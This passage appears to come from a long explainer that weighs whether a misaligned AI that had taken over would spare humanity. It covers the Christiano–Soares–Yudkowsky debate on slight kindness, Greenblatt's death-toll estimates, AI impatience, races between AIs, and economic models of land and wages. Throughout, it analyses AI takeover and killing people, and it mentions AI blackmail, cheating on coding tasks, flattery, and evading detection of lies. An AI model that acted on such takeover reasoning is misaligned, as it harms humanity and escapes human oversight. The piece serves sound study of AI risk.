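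Christiano rejects Soares's account of how people help others. He argues that most people would choose a different plan if the creatures they were trying to help really disliked the first one. Soares and Christiano are describing different wishes. Someone who wants there to be flourishing fish will accept better fish as a substitute, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who wants these particular fish to get what they want. An AI would need the second kind of wish for a small share of its resources to help the people now alive.

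### Errands nobody gets around to

An agent may not pay for a good deed even when it values the deed above the price. Greenblatt observes that organizations almost never fulfil their tiniest priorities, and the model can account for this by adding an overhead cost. Suppose a firm values a small good deed at $100 and the deed costs $77. If finding the right recipient and approving the payment takes $50 of staff time, the firm is better off not doing it. This overhead doesn't shrink with the deed, so it matters most for the smallest deeds.

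An AI might have very low overheads. It would also find humans hard to overlook, since they live where it would be building its first factories. But it could notice them without making an exception for them. A builder may know there is an ants' nest on the plot and still pour the concrete, because protecting the nest would mean changing the plan.

Long plans create a further difficulty. The commenter with the peaches imagines an AI that chooses somewhat at random, picking the options it likes more often but not always. Asked once whether to preserve Earth, it has a reasonable chance of answering yes. But if the plan takes many steps, the AI gets many opportunities to change its mind. If it had a 40 percent chance of choosing to preserve Earth at each of ten steps, it would do so at all ten about once in 10,000 tries. An AI's answer to a quick question could therefore be a poor guide to what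 it ends up doing. This calculation assumes that the AI chooses afresh at every step. An AI that decided once and stuck to its decision would still have a 40 percent chance of preserving Earth.

Greenblatt thinks there is around a 20 percent chance that a small motive to keep people alive would be insufficient, because AIs might be very impatient, race one another, or never get around to acting on the motive. The commenter thinks the reverse, that small motives fail by default unless an AI has some special feature that makes them count. The commenter is right if the AI's preferences are linear, and Greenblatt is right if they are logarithmic. If the wish to keep people alive is satiable, the answer depends on whether satisfying it is worth more to the AI than a month.

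### When a low cost predicts payment

A low cost is good evidence that an agent will make a concession if most of the following hold:

- **The agent has some reason to make it.** The reason need not be affection. One commenter compares humanity to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store. An owner who dislikes it may keep it anyway, in case a buyer turns up.
- **The reason is worth more than the best other use of the same resources.** Other uses include any cheaper or more appealing way of satisfying the same wish.
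- **The agent's concern keeps up with the cost.** If the concession costs a share of everything, as a delay does, a concern of fixed size may be too small in a large universe. The agent's main goal needs to have diminishing returns, or the agent needs to reserve a share of its resources for others or refuse to do certain kinds of harm.
- **The agent can afford everyone with an equally good claim.** Otherwise, it needs a reason to prefer this claimant.
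- **The cost is small by the agent's own standards.** If an AI had a discount rate of just 1 percent a year, a month's delay would take away about 0.08 percent of the value of its future. That is about eight million times as much as one ten-billionth.
- **A small loss stays small.** An AI in a close race with others might lose a large share of its eventual resources by pausing for a month.
- **Someone actually does it.** The agent has to notice the opportunity, find it worth the trouble, and stick to the decision for as long as the concession lasts.

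## Whether an AI would care even a little

An AI that cared about people only slightly might still spare Earth if doing so meant giving up at most one ten-billionth of the cosmic endowment. Paul Christiano thinks a misaligned AI could easily care that much. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think it probably wouldn't, and that even if it did, its way of caring would probably do people little good.

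The dispute began with an essay in which Soares argued that AIs won't automatically share the human ideal of concern for all kinds of beings. Christiano accepted that claim but objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms. He was arguing only about tiny amounts of kindness, enough for an AI to make a trivial effort for a weaker species but not a big sacrifice. He also thought an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, and that society should strongly avoid one.

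### The evidence from one kind species

Christiano starts from humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want. Someone who cares about cows wants actual cows to get what they want, not just a world that contains cow-shaped objects. People kill cows because they benefit from it, and Christiano thinks they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. He estimates that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist.

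He doesn't derive the figure of one millionth, but it is a low threshold. A millionth of a $100 trillion world economy is $100 million a year, and wildlife conservation alone receives far more than that. Much of that money protects species, though, which isn't the same as giving individual animals what they want.

As Christiano understands them, Soares and Yudkowsky are about 90 percent sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to such preferences. That is a million times less than his lower bound for humans. He thinks nobody should be so confident when humans, the only known example, are evidence against the claim.

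He also argues that messy minds have more chances to be kind. Suppose an AI has 1,000 unrelated wants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With only the hundred wants that Yudkowsky imagines, it would be just under 10 percent. But the argument works only if the wants are unrelated. If one feature of the AI's training makes all of them indifferent to people, having more of them doesn't make kindness more likely.

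Training would also do little to remove a trace of kindness, because an AI that spends a trillionth of its effort on being kind performs almost exactly as well as one that spends none. Christiano concludes that the outcome depends on the quirks of minds and training methods. The same point limits his case, since training also couldn't reward kindness that has so little effect on performance.

A sceptic could say that Christiano chose to ask about kindness in AI only because humans happen to be kind. Christiano replies that this criticism would be fair if someone predicted that AIs would like art because humans do. But he argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, even if the species wasn't kind itself. This is a good answer to the criticism, but it still leaves him with humans as his only example.

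### Where human kindness came from

Yudkowsky thinks the example is weak evidence about AI because human kindness depended on a series of accidents. He and Soares describe several in "Human Values Are Contingent," part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For example, early humans needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model, since other people's brains worked similarly. But they also felt some of what they imagined others feeling, which may be why people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike body or brain, so it has to learn about human pain from scratch, and it could do so without feeling anything.

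In the same account, friendship grew out of the need for allies, when humans weren't clever enough to work out exactly whom they would benefit from helping. Aliens who were better at arithmetic might have evolved to help relatives in proportion to shared ancestry, and never developed general goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares also give culture a role, saying that the Christian belief that God created everyone helped end most slavery. They would be sad but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about beings like humans, and they think such care is much less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI. In an earlier essay, *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argued that minds could do everything that kindness did for human ancestors without being kind.

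Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from a long list of causes. If ten separate things made humans kinder, some other things would probably make aliens and AIs kinder. Kindness would also vary less from one species to another than if it depended on a single accident, just as the average of ten dice is usually closer to 3.5 than a single roll is.

This reply assumes that each cause adds some kindness on its own. If kindness needed all ten causes at once, a longer list would make it rarer. The assumption seems more plausible for very small amounts of kindness, because someone with no religion still winces when a stranger's toe is crushed.

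Christiano lists similar causes for AI. Companies train AIs to imitate humans, who are known to be kind. They also train them in settings where kindness to humans is useful and people expect it. Yudkowsky expects such training to produce something that resembles kindness only in familiar situations. Evolution shaped people to seek nutritious food and have children, yet they invented ice cream and condoms. But Christiano points out that human kindness survived in new circumstances, so he doesn't see why AI kindness couldn't. He says a probability near zero "seems like a joke", though he would accept one of 50 percent or somewhat lower.

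He found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution made humans kind before they were very clever. If it had kept shaping them afterwards, it might have replaced their general warmth with careful calculation. Developers do keep training AIs as they become more capable. Christiano thinks this training would eliminate kindness only if being kind were a disadvantage in it, and that enough training on tasks where kindness was a serious liability would eventually do so. For this reason, one reader of the exchange remained pessimistic about AIs despite becoming more optimistic about aliens.

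Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally when a brain learns what is rewarding, so it didn't have to evolve for its social benefits. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answers in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains can easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If he is right, an AI could notice that a person's pain resembles damage to itself and still not mind the person's pain.

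### Caring in the wrong way

Soares uses the word "pseudokindness" for using some share of one's resources to give existing weaker agents what they want. An AI that used a trillionth of its resources this way would be "pico-pseudokind". He concedes that if such an AI satisfied people's preferences in exactly the right way, there would be a decent chance that the people now alive would enjoy their future. But he thinks there are many ways to satisfy people's preferences and few of them go well.

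If an AI granted every wish, only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. A baby doesn't wish to grow up, so an AI that granted only the baby's present wishes might keep it a baby forever. Teenagers might permanently commit themselves to a foolish philosophy. To do right by people, the AI would need to care about what they would want if they were wiser, instead of their immediate wishes.

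*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives more examples of what an AI that cared a little might do. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might steer people's development to suit its own odd tastes. If it counted all living things as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. It might put digital copies of people in a simulated world, where whoever first learned to control the simulation would rule it until the stars burned out. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI not to care about people at all, so they don't predict any of these outcomes.

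They also warn that an AI with some human values would not necessarily have a little of each. An AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might give people the same perfect day over and over. In the transcript of a follow-up session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare humanity, but said that building in a tiny amount of care was as hard as building in complete care. He compared it to writing a computer system that runs Windows 11 only occasionally, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

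Yudkowsky's comparison to writing Windows may overstate the difficulty, because today's language models already know a great deal about what people want. But developers don't know how to make sure that an AI acts on that knowledge when it has the power to do something else.

Christiano asks how humans would treat a weaker species that could talk. He imagines its members debating this before the humans arrive. One expects the humans to let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another expects the humans to transform their society in a way as bad as murdering them. Christiano finds the second prediction implausible, because people who try to respect others' preferences usually give them some autonomy. He thinks humans could avoid killing anyone without first working out what the species would want if it were perfectly wise.

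Others in the discussion supported him. One said that anyone worried about misunderstanding aliens can simply leave them alone. Another said that the wish not to die is so simple and deep that almost any measure of what people want should include it.

Soares answered that people have inconsistent preferences and might agree to each step of a plan but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He also moved some way towards Christiano, and by the end gave more weight to the possibility that an AI would warp people instead of killing them. His examples are better evidence against a good future than against survival, since many of them leave people alive.

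### Cruelty can be cheap too

One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of other human traits, such as enjoyment of an enemy's suffering or of power over others. The commenter would perhaps prefer that such an AI kill everyone. This objection is a serious problem for the tiny-fraction argument, because an AI that had preserved humanity could mistreat people with almost no extra resources.

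Christiano accepted that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, and his 50 percent estimate included AIs that want something incompatible with human survival. But he thought training was much less likely than evolution to produce spite, because spite gains an AI nothing during training. He thought an AI that learned to make threats would probably use them as a tactic and not enjoy them. The commenter replied that developers might create spite by having AIs compete with one another or by trying to teach them a sense of justice.

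Human writing contains both kindness and cruelty, so it doesn't settle whether an AI trained on it would be kind. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that an AI that picked up wants from everything it read would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven, unless something biased it towards what people speak of fondly. Companies do create such a bias by training their models to be helpful and avoid cruelty. This is a fair reason to expect kindness more often than cruelty, but even a small chance of cruelty on this scale would matter a lot.

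In the Redwood Research notes, Ryan Greenblatt estimates about an 8 percent chance that many people die because AIs actively want them dead or drastically altered. His estimate is low partly because he expects that an AI that reflected on its goals would end up caring about something less specific than the condition of people now alive. But the same reflection could remove a slight kindness towards those people.

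### What AIs learn from human text

The developers of today's leading models first train them to predict human writing, and this is central to the newer arguments. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written on behalf of their company, Mechanize. The book's supplement cites blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, flattery and antisemitic outbursts by AI models as signs of alien drives. The reply points out that humans do all these things.

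They also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can change a brain only by changing genes, whereas training directly adjusts the connections in an AI's network, which they think resembles learning during a person's life. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, so they expect an AI that learns from people to acquire values much like those people's.

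If Barnett and colleagues are right, an AI would probably have far more than a trillionth of kindness. But it might also have human selfishness, and a commenter on their essay observed that a single human who became superintelligent could be very dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies. However, people lack the long experience with superintelligences that they have with co-workers.

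Byrnes accepts that today's models aren't ruthless, and he thinks this is because they imitate humans. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that to go far beyond what humans have done, a superintelligence must instead search for actions that bring about the results it wants. He warns that such a search can make a harmless goal dangerous. An AI that wants people to be happy might forcibly drug them, and one that learned not to lie might only avoid getting caught lying.

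In the comments, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress in science, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that they would have to judge ideas by their results, and that over the centuries this would dilute the influence of human writing. A commenter objected that humans also made progress by pursuing results, but their social instincts kept them from being ruthless, and an AI that imitated people well enough might acquire both the pursuit of results and the social instincts.

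Christiano's argument requires only that a trace of kindness survive, so dilution alone might not defeat it. The possibility of forced drugging is a bigger problem for the argument, because an AI could still care about people's happiness and do terrible things to them. Experiments can show how kind current models are, but not whether that kindness would last through centuries in Byrnes's box.

In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (2026) argues that each side is right about something. He still thinks that careful thought about superintelligence gives good reasons to expect it to be ruthless, unless researchers make a breakthrough in alignment.

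### What the estimates depend on

In the Redwood Research notes, published in September 2025, Greenblatt estimates an 85 percent chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether their own or the result of trade. He also estimates a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, so the chance that a motive exists and works is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 percent. He gives a 30 percent chance that the AIs would have a much stronger motive, enough to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping people alive, which would make failure a little less likely.

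Allowing for AIs that don't want rapid growth, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity at about 25 percent, including a 15 percent chance of extinction. He raises the extinction figure by 4 percentage points for AIs that actively want people dead or transformed and by about 5 for killing during the takeover itself, then rounds the total to 25 percent. He expects about 35 percent of people to die even if humanity avoids extinction. Altogether, he expects a takeover to kill around half of the people now alive.

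He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and he didn't have time to discuss the reasons for care in detail. In a later comment on the Redwood Research notes, he estimated about a 35 percent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. Separately, he gave about a 75 percent chance that trade would persuade them to spend that much, if they cared about trade with distant parties and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

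Most of his optimism depends on trade. If he counted only the AI's own kindness, the chance that a motive exists and works would fall from about 70 percent to 0.35 × 0.8, or 28 percent. Kindness and trade also aren't independent reasons. Greenblatt agreed that if humans turned out, on reflection, not to care about rescuing other humans, he would be more pessimistic about both AIs and their trading partners.

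Other readers gave lower estimates. One put the chance that AIs would have even a small reason to keep people alive at 10 to 15 percent, with only 1 percent for care that comes from training. This reader argued that an AI that developers had managed to make really care about people probably wouldn't have taken over. If the training only partly worked, the reader thought, the AI would probably fill its world with crude simulated humans who constantly praised its work.

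That is a good reason to expect less kindness from AIs that take over than from AIs in general. But it treats kindness as something developers must deliberately achieve, and humans evolved kindness without anyone aiming for it. Another commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought it would be odd for an AI to have no kindness at all, but still put the chance of its saving humanity at no more than about 25 percent. The commenter mainly doubted whether an AI that cared slightly would set aside a share of its resources, since caring slightly may not lead it to give anything.

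A takeover might also kill people before an AI's slight kindness could help them. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expects takeover to kill about 89 percent of people on average. He thinks it would usually kill either very few people or nearly everyone. If an AI's factories began to boil the oceans, people would fight back, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. A takeover would kill about half of humanity only if the AI cared enough to spare some people but not enough to spare billions of others. Levin compares this pattern to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board, while only a few kill an intermediate share.

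Greenblatt accepts that a very small motive to spare people would do little to prevent deaths during a takeover. But he points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI might gain power gradually, until killing people no longer helped it. Critics answer that an AI, unlike coup leaders, wouldn't need people to rule over. Slight kindness therefore matters most if the AI is so much stronger than humanity that people can't threaten it.

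### Surviving without power

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov predicts that humanity will probably survive but never regain control of its future. He observes that the species at risk of extinction are those that take a lot of resources to preserve, and that farm animals suffer because people get something from them. A superintelligence would need nothing from humans, and once it was strong enough, it could protect them safely using few resources. Nesov thinks training on human writing, or partial success at alignment, might give AIs as much concern for humanity as people would have for a civilization of intelligent octopuses. The AIs would also have to keep that concern from fading in their successors.

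He expects people to live comfortably on humanity's small share of resources, because the AIs could share their technology without losing anything. But people would have too little matter and energy to grow into minds as powerful as the AIs. In the very distant future, when resources throughout the universe ran low, this small share would also limit how long people could survive.

A commenter called this outcome a "very fragile equilibrium" because people would die out if AIs valued them slightly less and would share power if AIs valued them slightly more. But the range between the two could be very wide. If sparing Earth takes a ten-billionth of an AI's resources, an AI willing to give humanity a thousandth could give 10 million times as much and still keep nearly all the power. The lower end of the range is the greater danger, especially with an AI that cares about humanity's survival but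 not about the people now alive. Nesov acknowledges that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be humans to raise the first generation.

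## How growth and competition change the price

Even an AI that wished people well might leave them with only a small share of the world's resources. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that economic growth could drive up the price of food and other essentials until a minute share bought very little. This is an objection to the intuitive idea that a small share would become easier to live on as the economy grew, since people need only so much food and space. The paper attributes a version of this idea to Nick Bostrom, who argued that if total output became astronomical, even a minute share of it would be a fortune.

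### Land in a growing economy

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard model to study an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every job. Output is

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so an economy with twice as much labour, capital and land produces twice as much. Investment can add machines and AI workers, but it can't add land.

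In a competitive market, the rent on a piece of land equals what that land adds to output, Y. One more unit adds cY/W, so the total rent on all W units is cY. If c is 0.2, landowners collect 20 percent of output, whether the economy is as large as today's or a million times larger.

Suppose rent on all land is 20 percent of output, and a government reserves 10 percent of the land for people. The rent on the reserve would be 2 percent of output. Total output falls by about the same amount, because 0.9 to the power of 0.2 is 0.979. This share does not shrink as the economy grows. The people on the reserve eat no more than before, but the value of what machines could produce there rises in step with the economy. The loss might increase, because an economy with less output builds fewer machines. If the economy can build more of everything except land, its output eventually becomes proportional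 to its land, and the reserve then reduces output by 10 percent.

People who rent have a similar problem. If humanity received a billionth of the world's output and spent all of it on rent, it could afford five billionths of the land. On Earth, that is about three quarters of a square kilometre for all of humanity to share. The area would be no larger if output grew a millionfold.

These results depend on how easily other inputs can replace land, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Barnett's model sets it at 1, which keeps land's share of output constant. If the elasticity were 0.5, perhaps because every machine needed some land and sunlight, a hundredfold increase in all the other inputs would raise land's share from 20 percent to 96 percent, and the reserve would reduce output by nearly 10 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the same increase would lower land's share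 to about 2 percent, and the reserve would reduce output by a quarter of 1 percent.

Land is still cheap in many places. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of the median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But land might become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories began to fill the world.

Expanding into space would have the opposite effect because it would give the economy far more "land", which in the model can stand for any essential input that investment can't increase. If the scarce input is sunlight and the economy collects all of the Sun's, the light that falls on Earth is one part in 2.2 billion of the supply. With c at 0.2, leaving that light alone would reduce output by about one part in 11 billion. Earth is a tiny fraction of the economy's resources only after the economy has spread through the solar system,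 because nearly all of the resources it uses before then come from Earth.

### Early shares and final shares

Suppose that sparing Earth halves the materials and energy an AI can use at the start, and that its industry doubles every year. After a year, the AI has as much as it could have started with by using Earth. It stays a year behind from then on, so at any later date it has half of what it could have had.

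This lasts only until the AI runs out of places to expand into. A decision that halves its resources now makes it fill the reachable universe a year late. On the earlier estimates of how fast galaxies slip out of reach and starlight goes to waste, that delay loses it about a billionth of the total. Even an AI that had to start with a thousandth of what it could have used would be only about ten doublings behind, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

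Nobody knows how long a doubling would take. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) reviews the economic models and concludes that machines that can build more of themselves would dramatically raise the growth rate. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker and, by working around the clock, pays for itself in six weeks. This is a reason to expect rapid growth at first, but the payback time isn't an estimate of the doubling time. Robots would drive down the wages that make them so profitable, and building more of them also requires mines, power stations and factories.

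People who disagree about the size of the sacrifice may therefore be describing the same AI at different times. A patient AI with no rivals would care about the final share, while an impatient one would care more about the early share. For an AI with rivals, an early loss might be permanent.

### Impatience

In the Redwood Research notes, Ryan Greenblatt worries about an impatient AI that would lose much more than one part in a million of what it values if it were delayed by a month. Even slight impatience would be enough. A discount rate of 0.0012 percent a year already amounts to a loss of one part in a million a month, and an AI with that rate would value something 58,000 years away half as much as the same thing today.

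| Discount rate per year | Years until a good is worth half as much | Value lost through a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0012% | 58,000 | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 690 | 0.008% |
| 1% | 70 | 0.08% |
| 10% | 7 | 0.8% |

Even the most patient AI in this table would lose ten thousand times as much from a month's delay as an AI that cared only about the loss of stars and galaxies.

An impatient AI would also care less about the distant future. If it discounted the future by 1 percent a year, nearly all of the value would come from the first thousand years, when it could travel at most a thousand light years. It would therefore place almost no value on the distant galaxies that make Earth seem so small.

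Greenblatt adds that an AI might act as if it were impatient for other reasons, such as believing that it had a small chance of losing power in each month it remained on Earth. If that chance were one in a million, it would have the same effect as an annual discount rate of 0.0012 percent.

His reply is that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from seizing power, especially if much of the value has gone by the time it succeeds, and more reason to accept a deal that humans offer now. This is convincing for a very impatient AI. At a discount rate of 50 percent a year, a takeover that took a year would make the prize worth a third less to the AI, so a modest payment today might look better.

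The reply is much weaker for an AI that is only mildly impatient. At a discount rate of 0.0012 percent a year, an AI would lose about one part in 80,000 of the prize during the same takeover, which would hardly deter it. At 1 percent, it would lose only about a hundredth. Across a wide range of discount rates, an AI would be patient enough to take over the world but wouldn't wait a month for people it barely cared about. Whether an AI in that range waited would depend on how much it cared, and a concern worth a billionth of its resources would be far too small.

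### Competition between AIs

Greenblatt's notes also cover an industrial race between several AIs. Suppose two AIs are equally large and each doubles in size every month. If one pauses for a month to spare Earth, its rival becomes twice as large, leaving the AI that paused with a third of the total instead of half. If both then grow at the same rate and later divide the universe according to their size, the AI that paused never makes up the loss. It ends up with a third less than it would have had without the pause, whereas an AI with no rival would lose only a ten-billionth of its resources.

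Smaller concessions would also noticeably reduce the AI's share. If moving people into shelters delayed the AI by only two days, its share would fall from 50 percent to about 48.8 percent. A month's pause would do more damage if there were more competitors. One AI out of ten would fall from 10 percent of the total to about 5.3 percent, losing nearly half its share. Slower growth would make the loss smaller. If the AIs doubled once a year, a month's pause would reduce the share of one of two AIs only from 50 percent to about 48.6 percent.

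A lead might also matter more than this arithmetic implies. Launching probes to every reachable galaxy would take only hours of the Sun's energy output, so if one AI controlled that output a month before its rival did, it could send probes to all of them first. If the AIs respected the claims of whoever arrived first, or the first arrivals could defend themselves, the one that waited might end up with almost nothing.

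Greenblatt expects competition to be fatal only if the AIs can't coordinate and any one of them would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by keeping people alive. If both AIs waited, each would still have half, and they would lose only the ten-billionth that a single AI would lose. An AI that cared slightly about people could offer its rival a little more than this loss to wait as well. The rival would gain more by racing ahead while the first AI waited, but it couldn't count on that, because the first AI would refuse to wait alone.

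The difficulty is that each AI would need to check that the other wasn't secretly building factories, and one that cheated could gain a sixth of everything within a month. AI companies that would slow down only if their competitors did have a similar problem trusting each other. Superintelligences might be much better than people at inspecting each other and making binding promises. But if they took months to agree, their industry could ruin Earth before the agreement took effect.

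### Paying with work

People might not have to depend on kindness if they could earn the resources they needed. The usual argument that they could comes from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. He showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The gains depend on comparative advantage, or which country gives up less of one good to make another.

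Yudkowsky explains this with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs six hours to make 10 hot dogs and four hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs ten hours for each batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. But in the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia can make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. So Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they trade 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both end up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

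Yudkowsky accepts this result but denies that it would save anyone from a superintelligence. He compares paying an AI for sunlight to raising $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Arnault might enjoy the cookie enough to pay $77 for it if he had to, but he can buy one for much less. An AI could likewise produce whatever people had to offer using fewer resources than those people would need to live.

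Ricardo's calculation also assumes that the workers in both countries continue to exist. Suppose a farmer's work is worth $10 a day to an AI, and machines on her land could produce $100 a day. The AI gains something by trading with her, but it gains much more by taking her land. Yudkowsky points out that when Europeans reached new continents, the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. Comparative advantage had no bearing on whether the Europeans could take the land, which depended on power.

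If AIs obeyed property law, people would be in a stronger position. An AI would have to buy the farmer's land, and she could live on the money. Economists who study wages after full automation nearly always assume that AIs would obey property law.

### What AIs and people both need

The economist Noah Smith argues that people could still have well-paid work even if AI became better than them at every task. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, he imagines an amount of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value by treating a patient for an hour, while a human doctor would produce only $200. But if the same computing power could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, using it for medicine would forgo $1,000 of value, so it makes sense to have the AI do the engineering and pay the human to see the patient.

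Critics often tell Smith that he underestimates how cheap computing will become. He replies that this wouldn't matter, because more AI would make society richer, and the extra spending would raise the value of AI's best uses. That might be true for a while, but it isn't guaranteed. If there were enough AI to do all the engineering worth $2,000, the next unit would go to something less valuable, and medicine would eventually become the most valuable use left.

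Smith's argument depends on a condition that many readers missed and that he stressed when he reposted the piece. Comparative advantage protects human workers if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chips would do this because people don't need chips to live, but a shortage of energy or land would limit people too. If the owners of AI could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food.

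Smith gives two examples of markets moving an essential resource away from people who needed it. Agricultural businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which has sometimes left households short, and historians think that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. He nevertheless thinks chips may remain the main limit. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips hard to produce. He also expects most governments to step in before AI starves anyone. These are reasonable grounds for optimism about the next few decades, but the argument about chips would be weaker if AIs could build their own chip factories.

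### Horses

Yudkowsky and Smith both use horses as a warning. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles still displaced them. According to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958, a drop of 87 percent.

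Horses worked as well as before, but tractors were faster. In a 1943 study in the South, using a tractor instead of mules for certain jobs saved up to half of the operating expenses per acre. A free horse would still have been of some use to farmers, but it needed feed, a stable and somebody to look after it, and farmers could use those resources better elsewhere. Between 1948 and 1958, slaughterhouses turned about 40 percent of the animals that disappeared from farms into animal food, mostly for cats and dogs.

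The decline wasn't total. In 1956, about 15 percent of the remaining horses and mules, nearly 600,000 animals, did no farm work or were used only for riding. Some owners apparently kept horses because they liked them. Others kept them for light work, often for fewer than ten days a year, on farms too small to justify a tractor. Affection and odd jobs preserved a small part of the population, and one would expect roughly the same for people if AIs felt about them as farmers felt about horses.

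Unlike horses, which had no claim on the profits from the tractors that replaced them, people can own land, invest, vote and pass laws to keep resources for themselves. These differences matter as long as the law holds, but after a takeover the AIs would decide how far to honour people's claims.

### Wages below subsistence

Barnett uses the model with fixed land to argue that wages could fall below the level people need to survive. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. AGI would greatly increase the supply of workers, since AIs could do everything people do.

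With exponents of 0.5 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.2 for land, a thousandfold rise in the number of workers, human and artificial, would cut wages to about 3 percent of their former level if the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same. If that stock also rose a thousandfold, wages would fall only to about a quarter of their former level. A fourfold improvement in technology would then restore wages to their original level.

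Barnett thinks technology might well keep wages high for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but he doubts it could do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slowed, more AIs and machines would crowd onto the same land and wages would fall.

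In an economy that depends on human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people die and the survivors become scarcer. With AIs, the lowest possible wage would instead depend on the energy an AI needs to do the same work, which could be much less than a person needs. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

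Comparative advantage is compatible with all of this. A person can always find work at a low enough wage, but that wage may not buy a meal. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly objects that the theory leaves out how much people would earn and how many jobs there would be. Barnett adds that he isn't predicting starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

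### What recent models predict

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages, using a model in which only computing power and human skill are scarce. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which need not. If people alone did some kind of bottleneck work, the amount of it would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew. So AIs eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage.

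People can still do these jobs, but each earns only the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing a nurse for an hour used computing power that could otherwise produce $50 of goods, she could earn $50 an hour. Her wage would stop rising, however rich the economy became, because in Restrepo's model the price of computing power settles at a constant level. Smith expects that price to rise without limit.

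Labour's share of income would fall almost to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and up to 10⁵⁴ for the computing power the economy might one day have. At these upper estimates, eight billion people would supply about one part in 10²⁶ of the total. But workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn their old wages.

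This is the tiny-fraction argument in its most favourable form, since people would receive almost none of the world's income and still be no poorer on average. But it assumes that the people in the zone wouldn't need anything that the AI economy also used. Restrepo acknowledges that if land or energy were scarce, they would have to compete for it and the argument would no longer hold. He expects AI to increase the supply of both, and says that even if it didn't, wages and rents together would still rise, because people own the land as well as their labour. However, somebody who owned no land would receive none of the rent and could still end up poorer.

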